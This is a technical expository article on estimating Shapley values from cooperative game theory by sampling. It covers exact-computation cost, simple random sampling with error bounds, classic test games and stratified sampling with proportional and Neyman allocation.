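# Estimating Shapley values by sampling: the accuracy and cost of random, stratified, least-squares and orthogonal-array estimators

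## What is the Shapley value, and why estimate it by sampling?

The Shapley value is a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing what a group earns among its members. Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953, in *A value for n-person games*. Each member's share is the average amount that member adds on joining, over every order in which the group could form. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Van Campen, Hamers and colleagues (2016), in *A New Approximation Method for the Shapley Value*, mention its use for airport landing fees, the cost of carrying water from reservoirs to users in a river basin, and the search for genes that matter to a body function.

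The Shapley value is an average over every possible order of the players, and thirty players can be ordered in more than 10<sup>32</sup> ways. People who need the value for a group of that size usually estimate it from a sample, so they need to know how large the error is and how much computation it takes to reduce it.

### Definition

A cooperative game consists of a set $N$ of $n$ players and a value function $v$, which gives every coalition $S$ (any set of players) a worth $v(S)$, with $v(\emptyset)=0$. The worth may be a profit or a cost, or it may be 1 for a coalition that wins a vote and 0 for one that loses. When player $i$ joins a coalition $S$, the worth changes by $v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$, which is called the marginal contribution of $i$.

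An order $\sigma$ is a permutation of all the players, read as the sequence in which they join. Write $P_i^\sigma$ for the players who come before $i$ in that sequence. The Shapley value of player $i$ is then

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\sigma}\left[v(P_i^\sigma\cup\{i\})-v(P_i^\sigma)\right].$$

There is an equivalent formula that runs over coalitions:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\right].$$

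The formulas agree because a marginal contribution depends on who has already joined, not on the order in which they joined. Fix a coalition $S$ without $i$. Its members can arrive in $|S|!$ sequences, and the players who come after $i$ can arrive in $(n-|S|-1)!$ sequences, so $|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!$ of the $n!$ orders put $S$ and nobody else ahead of $i$. Grouping the orders by $S$ turns the sum over orders into the sum over coalitions. The weight on $S$ also equals $\frac{1}{n}$ divided by the number of coalitions of size $|S|$ that leave out $i$. It is therefore the probability of drawing $S$ by picking a size from 0 to $n-1$ with equal chances and then picking a coalition of that size without $i$ at random. A single coalition of middling size has very little weight because so many others have the same size.

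Shapley arrived at the formula from axioms. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Approximation of the Shapley Values Based on Order-of-Addition Experimental Designs*, give the list of four that is now usual:

- Efficiency: the players' values add up to $v(N)$, the worth of the full group.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition containing neither of them have the same value.
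- Dummy: a player who adds nothing to any coalition has value zero.
- Additivity: if one game is the sum of two others, each player's value in it is the sum of that player's values in the two.

No other rule satisfies all four. The 1953 paper had only three axioms, one of which covered both efficiency and the dummy condition.

### A game with three players

Van Campen and colleagues illustrate the definition with a small game. Alone, player 1 is worth 1, player 2 is worth 3 and player 3 is worth 0. The pairs are worth $v(\{1,2\})=5$, $v(\{1,3\})=7$ and $v(\{2,3\})=4$, and the full group is worth 10. Take the order (3, 1, 2). Player 3 comes first and adds 0, player 1 raises the worth from 0 to 7, and player 2 raises it from 7 to 10. The same arithmetic for all six orders, each listed next to its reverse, gives:

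| Order | Player 1 adds | Player 2 adds | Player 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| (3, 2, 1) | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| (1, 3, 2) | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| (2, 3, 1) | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| (2, 1, 3) | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| (3, 1, 2) | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Average | 23/6 ≈ 3.83 | 20/6 ≈ 3.33 | 17/6 ≈ 2.83 |

Every row sums to 10, so the averages do too. The coalition formula gives the same answer with fewer terms. For player 1, the weights are 1/3 for joining nobody, 1/6 for joining player 2 alone, 1/6 for joining player 3 alone and 1/3 for joining both, so $\phi_1=\frac{1}{3}(1)+\frac{1}{6}(2)+\frac{1}{6}(7)+\frac{1}{3}(6)=\frac{23}{6}$.

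Player 3 is worth nothing alone but still receives 17/6, mostly because players 1 and 3 are worth so much together. Player 2 adds 3 or 4 in any order, while player 1 adds from 1 to 7 depending on the order. A small sample of orders will therefore estimate player 2's value closely but may be far off for player 1.

### The cost of exact computation

For a game with no known structure, computing the Shapley value exactly requires $v(S)$ for every non-empty coalition, because each one enters every player's value with a nonzero weight. With $n$ players there are $2^n-1$ such coalitions, so each additional player roughly doubles the work. This is still far fewer than the number of orders of the players. For example, 25 players form about 34 million coalitions but have about $1.6\times10^{25}$ orders.

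Van Campen and colleagues put the practical limit for exact calculation at about 25 players. This rule of thumb depends on how long one evaluation (one computation of $v(S)$) takes. The 34 million evaluations for 25 players take about half a minute at a microsecond each, but more than a year at a second each. Each extra player doubles the number of evaluations, so even fast evaluations soon become impractical. Van Campen and colleagues wanted to analyse a network of 69 people connected with the attacks of 11 September 2001. Evaluating all its coalitions would take almost 19 million years at a microsecond each.

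A compact description of a game does not, in general, make its Shapley value easy to compute. *On the Complexity of Cooperative Solution Concepts* (Deng and Papadimitriou, 1994) proves this for weighted majority games, in which each player has a whole number of votes and a coalition is worth 1 if it holds more than half of all the votes and 0 otherwise. Computing the Shapley value in these games is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

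The proof starts from a counting problem already known to be this hard: given some whole numbers with an even total $M$, how many subsets sum to exactly $M/2$? Turn each number into a player with that many votes, and add one more player with a single vote. The extra player changes the result only on joining a coalition that holds exactly $M/2$ votes. The hard instances can be chosen so that all the solutions have the same size, and then the extra player's Shapley value is a known constant times the number of solutions. A fast method for the Shapley value would thus be a fast method for counting. (Van Campen and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both cite the result as NP-completeness, but that term belongs to yes-or-no questions, and the theorem concerns a count.)

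The theorem still allows fast exact methods when the numbers are small. *A Survey of Algorithms for Calculating Power Indices of Weighted Majority Games* (Matsui and Matsui) gives an algorithm whose running time grows with $n^2$ times the number of votes needed to win, which is practical when that number is in the hundreds but not when it has fifty digits. *Linearly representable games and pseudo-polynomial calculation of the Shapley value* (Illés, 2022) extends this kind of result to a wider class of games that includes bankruptcy games, in which creditors divide an estate too small to pay them all.

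*Monte Carlo Methods for Calculating Shapley-Shubik Power Index in Weighted Majority Games* (2021) notes that even deciding whether a given player's value is above zero is NP-complete. An approximation guaranteed to lie within a constant factor of the true value would answer that question, so no fast one exists unless P = NP. Sampling avoids this obstacle because it only gives an estimate that probably lies within some fixed distance of the true value. A player whose true value is tiny but positive may therefore well get an estimate of exactly zero.

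### Sampling the Electoral College

The Shapley value is the mean of a very large population of marginal contributions, so it can be estimated from a sample. Irwin Mann and Lloyd Shapley did this for the United States Electoral College, which elects the president, in a 1960 RAND Corporation memorandum, *Values of Large Games, IV*. In their game, each state is a player that casts all its electoral votes together, and a coalition wins with a majority. When the states join a coalition one at a time, in any order, exactly one of them, the pivot, turns it from losing to winning. The pivot contributes 1 and every other state contributes 0. A state's Shapley value, called the Shapley–Shubik index in voting games, is therefore its probability of being the pivot in a random order. To estimate it, one shuffles the states many times and finds the fraction of shuffles in which that state is the pivot.

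Mann and Shapley already knew that some samples of orders are better than others. Matsui and Matsui describe a "cycling scheme" that Mann and Shapley found effective in their 1960 memorandum. The scheme picks one player, shuffles the others, and inserts the chosen player at every position in every cyclic shift of the shuffled order. A single shuffle of $n-1$ players therefore yields $n(n-1)$ orders. With three players, these are all six possible orders, so the scheme is exact. With 51 players, it yields 2,550 orders, and the chosen player holds each position in 50 of them.

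Two years later, Mann and Shapley (1962) computed the exact values of the 51-player game in *Values of Large Games, VI* and confirmed their earlier finding of a systematic bias towards the larger states. The bias is modest. In Matsui and Matsui's exact figures for the electoral votes of the 1990s, the largest state has 10.0 per cent of the votes (54 of 538) and an index of 10.8 per cent, while a state with three votes has 0.56 per cent of the votes and an index of 0.54 per cent.

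### Games with known answers

Measuring an estimator's error requires games that are large enough to be interesting but whose true Shapley values are known. Several families of games have a closed formula for these values.

The best-known example is the airport game. Aircraft share a runway, each needs a certain length, and a coalition's cost is the cost of the longest runway that any member needs. Littlechild and Owen (1973), in *A Simple Expression for the Shapley Value in a Special Case*, showed that splitting the cost of each stretch of runway equally among the aircraft that use it gives the Shapley value. If three aircraft need runways costing 6, 10 and 18, all three split the first 6, the two larger ones split the next 4, and the largest pays the remaining 8. The shares are 2, 4 and 12. This rule follows from the axioms, because each stretch is a game in which the aircraft that use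 it are interchangeable and the others are dummies, and additivity lets one sum the shares over the stretches.

Sums of unanimity games are more flexible. The unanimity game on a set $T$ pays 1 to any coalition that contains all of $T$ and 0 to any other, so each member of $T$ has the value $1/|T|$. If $v$ is a sum of such games with coefficients $c_T$, then

$$\phi_i=\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{c_T}{|T|}.$$

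Every game is such a sum. The coefficient of $T$ is $v(T)$ minus the coefficients of all the smaller sets inside $T$. In the three-player game, the single players have coefficients 1, 3 and 0, the pairs {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3} have 1, 6 and 1, and the full group has −2. Player 1's Shapley value is therefore $1+\frac{1}{2}+\frac{6}{2}-\frac{2}{3}=\frac{23}{6}$, as before.

This saves no work when a game is given only as a value function, because finding the coefficients takes all $2^n-1$ coalition values. It is useful for building test games. A tester can choose a few hundred sets and coefficients, then quickly compute both $v(S)$ and the true Shapley values, even with a hundred players. Deng and Papadimitriou's example of cities dividing the income from a highway network is the special case in which every $T$ is a pair, so each city receives half the income of every road that touches it.

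Such test games can make an estimator look more accurate than it generally is. If the single-player coefficients dominate, each player adds nearly the same amount in every order, so almost any sample gives a good estimate. A low error on such a game is weak evidence that the estimator will be accurate on games with strong interactions.

### Bias, variance and budget

An estimator is a rule that turns sampled values of $v$ into a number $\hat\phi_i$ meant to approximate $\phi_i$. Since the sample is random, so is $\hat\phi_i$, and its quality is a matter of how it behaves over repeated samples. Its bias is $E[\hat\phi_i]-\phi_i$, the gap between its average and the truth. Its variance is $E[(\hat\phi_i-E[\hat\phi_i])^2]$, the spread around its own average. The mean squared error combines them:

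$$E[(\hat\phi_i-\phi_i)^2]=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}.$$

The three-player game shows how bias and variance trade off. Suppose we draw one order at random and use player 1's marginal contribution in it as the estimate. The six possible estimates average 23/6, the Shapley value, so the bias is zero, and the variance is 233/36, or about 6.47. (For player 2 the variance is only 0.22.) A rule that always uses the order (2, 1, 3) always gives 2, so it has no variance but a bias of −11/6, and its mean squared error is about 3.36. This fixed rule is more accurate than a single random order. Averaging over two independent random orders reduces the variance to 3.24, which is already below the fixed rule's error. The variance keeps falling as the sample grows, while the fixed rule's error stays at 3.36.

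Such comparisons have to hold the amount of computation fixed. It is usually measured in evaluations, each of which computes $v(S)$ for one coalition $S$, and an estimator's budget is the number of evaluations it may use. Working through one order of $n$ players takes $n$ evaluations, one after each arrival, and yields a marginal contribution for every player, so a budget of 1,000 evaluations is enough for 100 orders of ten players. Counting evaluations makes sense when computing $v(S)$ is the slow step, as when each evaluation means running a simulation or refitting a statistical model. When computing $v(S)$ only means adding up a few votes, shuffling the players can take as long as evaluating the coalitions, and running time is the fairer measure.

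## How accurate is simple random sampling?

Simple random sampling draws player orders independently and uniformly and averages each player's marginal contributions over them. Mann and Shapley did this for voting games in 1960. Castro Cantalejo, Gómez González and Tejada Cazorla (2009), in *Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling*, described the method for general cooperative games, and later authors use their version as the benchmark for new estimators. They may not have been the first to describe it, since Benati, López-Blázquez and Puerto (2018), in *A stochastic approach to some values in cooperative games*, trace sampling estimates for general games to conference papers from 2004 and 2005 and call the 2009 method a rediscovery.

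### The algorithm

The inputs are the value function $v$ and the number of orders $m$.

1. Set a running total to zero for every player.
2. Draw one of the $n!$ orders, each with probability $1/n!$, independently of any earlier draws.
3. Let the players join in that order, starting from the empty coalition, whose worth is 0. After each arrival, compute the worth of the enlarged coalition, subtract its worth before the arrival, and add the difference to the newcomer's total. Keep the new worth for the next subtraction.
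4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are $m$ orders, then divide every total by $m$.

Step 3 uses $n$ evaluations per order, rather than the $2n$ needed to compute each contribution separately, because the worth after one arrival is also the worth before the next. Every order ends with the full group, so storing $v(N)$ reduces this to $n-1$ new evaluations for each order after the first.

Jansma (2026), in *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling*, applies the method to a game whose players are 14 factors in a climate model, such as carbon dioxide, methane and volcanic activity. Each evaluation is a run of the model. Computing the exact Shapley values takes all $2^{14}=16{,}384$ runs, including the baseline with no factors changed. If the sampled orders share no intermediate coalitions, each one needs 13 new runs, so sampling saves runs only if fewer than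 about 1,260 orders are accurate enough.

### Bias, efficiency and variance

Each sampled contribution of player $i$ is a random draw from a population with mean $\phi_i$. The average of $m$ draws therefore has expectation $\phi_i$, so the estimator is unbiased for every $m$.

The estimates are also efficient, meaning that they add up to exactly $v(N)$ in every sample. Within one order, the contributions are the successive differences $v(S_1)-v(\emptyset)$, $v(S_2)-v(S_1)$, ..., which sum to $v(N)$ because the intermediate terms cancel and $v(\emptyset)=0$. Averaging over orders preserves this sum. A dummy player's estimate is exactly zero because every term in its average is zero, but two interchangeable players have equal estimates only on average.

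Efficient estimates can still be inaccurate. Van Campen and colleagues sample the orders (1, 2, 3), (1, 3, 2) and (3, 1, 2) from the three-player game and get estimates of 3, 3.33 and 3.67. These add up to the correct total of 10, but their ranking of the players is the reverse of the true one, since the true values are 3.83, 3.33 and 2.83. The sample contains no order in which player 1 comes last and adds 6. Three random orders miss all such orders with probability $(2/3)^3$, or about 30 per cent.

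The variance follows from independence. Let $\sigma_i^2$ be the variance of player $i$'s marginal contribution in one random order. The variance of a sum of independent draws is the sum of their variances, so

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\phi_i)=\frac{1}{m^2}\cdot m\,\sigma_i^2=\frac{\sigma_i^2}{m}.$$

Player 1's contributions in the three-player game have variance $\sigma_1^2=233/36\approx6.47$. With $m=100$ orders, the variance of the estimate is 0.0647 and its standard error (the square root of the variance) is 0.254. Player 3 has the same standard error, and player 2's is only 0.047. Because the estimates must add up to 10 and player 2's varies little, an overestimate for player 1 nearly always comes with an underestimate of about the same size for player 3. Part of player 1's variance comes from its position in the order alone, since it always adds 1 when first and 6 when last. Stratified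 sampling removes that part.

The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of $m$, so halving it takes four times as many orders. The number of players does not appear in the formula, but it affects both $\sigma_i^2$ and the amount of computation each order requires.

### How many orders are enough?

There are three standard ways to choose the sample size $m$ so that the estimate lies within $\varepsilon$ of the true value with probability at least $1-\delta$. Each requires different knowledge about the game.

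The normal approximation relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent draws is approximately normal. Let $z$ be the number of standard errors that a normal variable exceeds in either direction with total probability $\delta$ (1.96 for $\delta=0.05$). Setting $z\sigma/\sqrt m\le\varepsilon$ gives

$$m\ge\frac{z^2\sigma^2}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Castro Cantalejo and colleagues use this formula.

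Chebyshev's inequality needs the variance but no assumption about the shape of the distribution. The squared error averages $\sigma^2/m$. If it reached $\varepsilon^2$ with a probability above $\sigma^2/(m\varepsilon^2)$, those cases alone would push the average above $\sigma^2/m$. The probability of an error of $\varepsilon$ or more is therefore at most $\sigma^2/(m\varepsilon^2)$, and it is at most $\delta$ when

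$$m\ge\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta\varepsilon^2}.$$

Hoeffding's inequality uses the range $r$, the gap between the player's largest and smallest marginal contributions. It bounds the probability of an error of $\varepsilon$ or more by $2\exp(-2m\varepsilon^2/r^2)$, which is at most $\delta$ when

$$m\ge\frac{r^2\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For player 1 in the three-player game, $\sigma^2\approx6.47$ and $r=7-1=6$. The table gives the number of orders needed for an error below $\varepsilon=0.5$. (Nobody would sample here, as the exact answer takes seven evaluations.)

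| Method | 95% confidence | 99% confidence | 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 100 | 172 | 281 |
| Hoeffding, known range | 266 | 382 | 548 |
| Chebyshev, known variance | 518 | 2,589 | 25,889 |

Chebyshev's sample size grows with $1/\delta$, while Hoeffding's grows only with $\log(1/\delta)$, so Hoeffding's advantage grows as the required confidence rises. If only the range $r$ is known, the variance can be as large as $r^2/4$, which happens when the contribution takes each of its two extreme values half the time. Saavedra-Nieves (2022), in *Sampling techniques for the approximation of solutions for TU games*, substitutes this worst case into Chebyshev's formula and finds that Hoeffding's sample size is smaller whenever $\delta\le0.23$.

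Chebyshev's formula requires fewer orders than Hoeffding's when the variance is small relative to the range. In a majority vote among 1,000 equal players, for example, the range is 1 but the variance is only 0.000999, so at 95 per cent confidence Chebyshev's formula requires about 1/92 as many orders.

In *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013) introduced the Chebyshev and Hoeffding sample sizes for general games because they objected to the normal approximation. The central limit theorem describes the limit of infinitely many draws, and for a finite sample the gap between the true distribution and the normal one depends on the distribution of the contributions, which is unknown in a general game. The objection is right in principle, but how much it matters depends on the game. Player 1's contributions are spread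 fairly evenly between 1 and 7, so the average of 100 draws is close to normal. The approximation is much worse when nearly all the contributions are zero.

Maleki and colleagues add a third bound for cases where the range $r$ is large compared with the Shapley value. Its error grows with $\sqrt{r/m}$. They write that the Hoeffding error grows with $r/m$, but solving the formula above for $\varepsilon$ gives $r/\sqrt m$, so the new bound improves the dependence on $r$ without worsening the dependence on $m$. Their bound contains unspecified constants, so it cannot be used to choose $m$. For games in which contributions are never negative, a simple argument gives a version without these constants. If a contribution lies between 0 and $r$, its square is at most $r$ times the contribution. Taking averages gives $\sigma^2\le r\phi$, so the standard error is at most $\sqrt{r\phi/m}$.

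All these formulas require a variance or range that the user rarely knows. Sometimes the user knows only that coalition values span a width $R$. Jansma points out that a marginal contribution can then lie anywhere from $-R$ to $R$, so the safe choice is $r=2R$. In the three-player game $R=10$, and setting $r=20$ raises the number of orders that Hoeffding's bound requires from 266 to 2,952. A user who also knows that no player ever lowers a coalition's worth can set $r=10$, which reduces the requirement to 738 orders.

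The variance can instead be estimated from a small pilot sample. Benati and colleagues do this for a game in which 30 players own a left glove, 15 own a right glove, and a coalition is worth the number of pairs it can form. From 500 pilot draws they estimate a variance of 0.0529 for a left-glove owner. For an error of 0.01 at 95 per cent confidence, the normal formula then gives 2,033 draws. The final estimates are 0.0497 for a left-glove owner (exact value 0.0448) and 0.9134 for a right-glove owner (exact value 0.9105), both within the target error.

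In this example, the true variance for a right-glove owner is about 0.081, which requires 3,131 draws, so a pilot sample should cover every player whose value matters. Benati and colleagues print a 95 per cent interval of 0.0495 to 0.0499 for the left-glove owner, but this excludes the exact value. Their formula, with the variance they report, gives an interval of about 0.040 to 0.059, which contains it.

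### Controlling the error for all players at once

If each player's estimate has a 95 per cent chance of meeting its error target, the chance that all the estimates do so can be lower. Among 100 players, about five estimates could miss their targets. Maleki and colleagues note that one set of orders can serve all players if $m$ is the largest sample size that any player requires, but the guarantee still applies to each player separately.

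A union bound extends it to everyone. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. This matters here because the estimates share the same orders and are therefore dependent. Allow each of the $n$ players a failure probability of $\delta/n$, and the total is at most $\delta$. With Hoeffding's inequality, and $r$ now the largest range of any player, Jansma obtains

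$$m\ge\frac{r^2}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}.$$

In the three-player game, this raises the sample size needed for 95 per cent confidence from 266 to 345. With 1,000 players, the sample size is about 2.9 times that for a single player. The same step with Chebyshev's inequality multiplies the sample size by $n$, so it is of little use for large groups.

### The test games of 2009

Castro Cantalejo and colleagues tested the estimator on five games whose Shapley values have simple formulas or were already in the literature. Parra Serret (2022), in *Càlcul del valor de Shapley*, describes the set-ups and the results:

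- Symmetric voting: a coalition of more than 500 of the 1,000 players wins, and each player's value is 0.001.
- The Electoral College, with 51 players holding from 3 to 45 votes.
- An airport game with 100 aircraft whose runways cost from 1 to 10.
- A shoe game: 50 players own a left shoe, 50 own a right shoe, and a coalition is worth its number of pairs. Each player's value is 1/2.
- A minimum spanning tree game: 100 players sit in a ring and must connect to a source. A link to the source costs 101, a link between neighbours costs 1, and a coalition pays for the cheapest network that connects its members. Each player's value is 2.

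Castro Cantalejo and colleagues computed 99 per cent error margins from the worst-case variance $r^2/4$. The table compares these margins with those from the true variances, for a million orders. The true variance for symmetric voting is $(n-1)/n^2$, as Benati and colleagues show. The other true variances follow from the standard deviations in *Estimation of the Shapley value by ergodic sampling* (Illés and Kerényi, 2019). The last column gives the number of orders needed for the standard error to fall to a tenth of the player's value.

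| Game and player | Shapley value | Margin from $r^2/4$ | Margin from true variance | Orders for a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric voting, any player | 0.001 | 0.00129 | 0.00008 | 99,900 |
| Electoral College, largest state | 0.088 | 0.00129 | 0.00073 | about 1,030 |
| Airport, costliest aircraft | 0.289 | 0.0129 | 0.0032 | about 1,900 |
| Shoes, any player | 0.5 | 0.00129 | 0.00129 | 100 |
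| Spanning tree, any player | 2 | 0.258 | 0.209 | about 164,000 |

The worst-case margin is exact for the shoe game, where a player adds 1 in half of the orders and 0 in the rest. For symmetric voting it is 16 times too wide. After a million orders it is still larger than the Shapley value being estimated, although the true standard error is only about 3 per cent of that value.

Parra Serret also reports the actual errors of the sampled estimates for $m=10^8$. In the Electoral College, the largest error over the 51 players was 0.000115 and the average was 0.00003. In the airport game, they were 0.00064 and 0.00015. These errors are larger than a sample of that size should produce. With $10^8$ orders, the largest state's standard error is 0.000028, so an error of 0.000115 would be about four standard errors. The figures for both games fit a sample of $10^7$ orders much better.

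The airport and shoe games have remained in use as tests, for example in *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions* (2023).

### Which games are hard?

The values in the last column of the table vary by a factor of more than 1,600. The two games with the largest values, spanning tree and symmetric voting, are hard for different reasons.

In the spanning tree game, large contributions of opposite sign nearly cancel. A player who joins before both neighbours needs a new link to the source and adds 101. A player who joins after exactly one neighbour adds 1. A player who joins after both merges two separate stretches of the ring, which saves a link to the source and adds $1+1-101=-99$, unless the player joins last, which closes the ring and adds 1. Illés and Kerényi give the probabilities as 1/3 for 101, 1/3 + 1/100 for 1, and 1/3 − 1/100 for −99. The contributions therefore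 have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 81.

The relative error in such a game depends on how a coalition's worth is defined. If worth is the saving over separate links to the source, the three contributions become 0, 100 and 200. The standard deviation is still 81, but each player's value is now 99, so 67 orders are enough for a 10 per cent standard error. *Approximating the Shapley Value of Minimum Cost Spanning Tree Games* (2026) defines worth as savings in this way. Its algorithm averages over random orders and, with high probability, keeps the relative error below any chosen level in time polynomial in the number of players.

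In voting games the trouble is rarity. If a player adds 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, the Shapley value is $p$, the variance is $p(1-p)$, and the standard error relative to the value is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p\,m}}.$$

For small $p$, the number of orders needed for a given relative error is thus proportional to $1/p$. A state with an index of 0.54 per cent needs about 18,400 orders for a 10 per cent standard error, 18 times as many as the largest state needs. The airport game has the same problem to a lesser degree. An aircraft that needs the most expensive runway adds nothing in nine orders out of ten, because another aircraft that needs the same runway has joined before it. In one order out of a hundred it joins first and adds the full 10, and those orders account for about a third of its value.

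Nothing in a sample shows that it has missed the rare orders. Suppose we sample 1,000 orders of the symmetric voting game with 1,000 players, which takes up to a million evaluations. Each order has one pivot, but about 368 players are never the pivot and get an estimate of zero, while others get two or three times their true value. The estimates still add up to exactly 1. For each of the 368 players, all the sampled contributions are zero, so the sample variance is also zero and the normal formula gives a confidence interval of zero width around the wrong answer. A pilot sample of 500 orders has the same weakness, because any given player has a 61 per cent chance of never being the pivot.

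## When does stratified sampling reduce the error?

In a random sample of orders, each player holds each position only roughly equally often, and this unevenness causes part of the error. Stratified sampling fixes in advance how often a player holds each position. A stratum is the set of all orders in which a given player holds a given position. The estimator samples each stratum separately, averages the player's marginal contributions within it, and then averages the stratum means.

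*Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (2021) credits Maleki with the first use of stratification for the Shapley value. *On stratified sampling for estimating coalitional values* (Saavedra-Nieves, 2022) also lists a 2006 paper by Fernández-García and Puerto-Albandoz.

### Variance within and between positions

Let $X$ be player $i$'s marginal contribution in a random order, and let $h$ be the number of players ahead of $i$. Each value of $h$ from 0 to $n-1$ has probability $1/n$. Let $\mu_h$ and $\sigma_h^2$ be the mean and variance of $X$ in stratum $h$, the set of orders with $h$ players ahead of $i$. The Shapley value $\phi$ is then the average of the $\mu_h$.

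The deviation of $X$ from the Shapley value has two parts: $X-\phi=(X-\mu_h)+(\mu_h-\phi)$. Square this and average over one stratum. The cross term vanishes, because $X-\mu_h$ averages zero there and $\mu_h-\phi$ is constant. What remains is $\sigma_h^2+(\mu_h-\phi)^2$, and averaging over the strata gives

$$\sigma^2=\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_{h=0}^{n-1}\sigma_h^2}_{\text{within strata}}+\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_{h=0}^{n-1}(\mu_h-\phi)^2}_{\text{between strata}}.$$

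For player 1 in the three-player game, the strata are:

| Players ahead | Player 1 adds | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 or 7 | 4.5 | 6.25 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The variance is 6.25/3 ≈ 2.08 within strata and 4.39 between them, for a total of 6.47. Player 3's variance splits in the same way. Player 2 adds 3 when first, 4 when second and 3 when last, regardless of who came before, so all of that player's variance lies between strata and one draw from each position gives the Shapley value exactly.

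### How many draws should each position get?

Suppose the estimator takes $m_h$ independent draws from stratum $h$ and $m$ in total. Its variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\phi)=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{h=0}^{n-1}\frac{\sigma_h^2}{m_h},$$

in which the between-strata part no longer appears.

Proportional allocation gives each stratum a share of the draws equal to its probability. Every position has probability $1/n$, so each gets $m/n$ draws. The variance of the estimate is then the within-strata variance divided by $m$. For player 1 that is $2.08/m$, compared with $6.47/m$ for simple random sampling. Since the between-strata variance cannot be negative, proportional allocation never has a higher variance than simple random sampling with the same number of draws. *Variance reduced Shapley value estimation for trustworthy data valuation* (2022) proves this for games whose players are pieces of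 training data.

The guarantee depends on allocating draws in proportion to each stratum's weight. Saavedra-Nieves considers allocating them in proportion to the number of coalitions in each stratum, but for the Owen value, which extends the Shapley value to players who have already formed groups. That rule would be a mistake for the Shapley value. With 100 players, the first 30 positions carry 30 per cent of the weight but would get fewer than one in 10,000 draws, apart from any minimum per stratum.

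The statistician Jerzy Neyman found the best allocation in 1934. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\Big(\sum_h\sigma_h\Big)^2=\Big(\sum_h\frac{\sigma_h}{\sqrt{m_h}}\sqrt{m_h}\Big)^2\le\Big(\sum_h\frac{\sigma_h^2}{m_h}\Big)\,m,$$

with equality when $m_h$ is proportional to $\sigma_h$. The smallest possible variance is therefore

$$\frac1m\Big(\frac1n\sum_h\sigma_h\Big)^2.$$

Neyman allocation sends draws where the contributions vary most. Player 1's standard deviations are 0, 2.5 and 0, so nearly all the draws go to the middle position, and the variance is $(2.5/3)^2/m\approx0.69/m$. With 100 draws, the standard error is 0.254 for simple random sampling, 0.144 for proportional allocation and 0.083 for Neyman allocation. (The last figure ignores the single draw that each of the other two positions needs.)

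The variance under proportional allocation depends on the mean of the squared standard deviations, and under Neyman allocation it depends on the square of their mean. The difference between these quantities is the variance of the $\sigma_h$ across strata, so Neyman allocation improves on proportional allocation only if some positions are noisier than others. *Compensating Demand Response Participants Via Their Shapley Values* (2014) ranks the three variances in this order for a game about electricity customers. It also notes that the $\sigma_h$ are not known beforehand.

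### Structured random sampling

Van Campen and colleagues designed a simple form of proportional allocation, which they call structured random sampling. The number of orders must be a multiple of $n$.

1. Draw $t\cdot n$ random orders and divide them into $n$ groups of $t$.
2. Take player $i$. In every order of group $j$, swap player $i$ with whoever holds position $j$.
3. Average player $i$'s marginal contributions over all the swapped orders.
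4. Go back to the original orders and repeat steps 2 and 3 for the next player.

After the swap, the other players are still in random order, so group $j$ is a random sample from the stratum in which $i$ holds position $j$. Each player holds each position exactly $t$ times.

Earlier, the random orders (1, 2, 3), (1, 3, 2) and (3, 1, 2) gave estimates of 3, 3.33 and 3.67 for players 1, 2 and 3. For player 1, the swaps turn these orders into (1, 2, 3), (3, 1, 2) and (3, 2, 1), with contributions of 1, 7 and 6, so the estimate becomes 4.67. The estimates for players 2 and 3 don't change. Player 1's estimate was 0.83 too low and is now 0.83 too high. In this game, three structured orders always leave player 1 with an error of exactly 0.83, because player 1 contributes either 2 or 7 in the middle position. Simple random sampling with three orders has a standard error of 1.47 for player 1.

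The new estimates add up to 11.67, although the group is worth 10. The method loses efficiency because, after the swaps, each player has a different set of orders and the intermediate worths no longer cancel. Following Castro Cantalejo and colleagues, Saavedra-Nieves multiplies all the estimates by the same factor so that they sum to $v(N)$. Here the factor is 10/11.67, and the estimates become 4.00, 2.86 and 3.14. The total squared error falls from 1.39 to 0.35, but player 2's estimate, which was exact, is now off by 0.48. If some values are positive and others negative, the estimates can sum to nearly zero, which can make the factor very large.

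The separate orders also require more evaluations, because the estimator can no longer reuse each computed worth for the next player. It uses only one player's contribution from each swapped order, and computing that contribution takes two evaluations, one of the coalition without the player and one with the player. The stratified sampler in shapiq, a Python library of Shapley estimators, also counts two evaluations per draw. Latin squares avoid the extra evaluations by balancing the positions of all players within one set of orders.

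Van Campen and colleagues generated 50 random games of 100 players, each a sum of 100 unanimity games on random sets with whole-number coefficients from −10 to 10. They measured the average percentage error over the players whose value exceeded 0.1 per cent of $v(N)$. With 5,000 orders, the error was 16 per cent for simple random sampling and 11 per cent for structured sampling. In a second run, they varied the number of players from 10 to 100, and the errors rose from 4 and 3 per cent to 13 and 9 per cent. The settings at 100 players were the same in both runs, so the difference between those results reflects which random games came up. The ratio of the structured error to the simple error at 100 players was about 0.69 in both runs.

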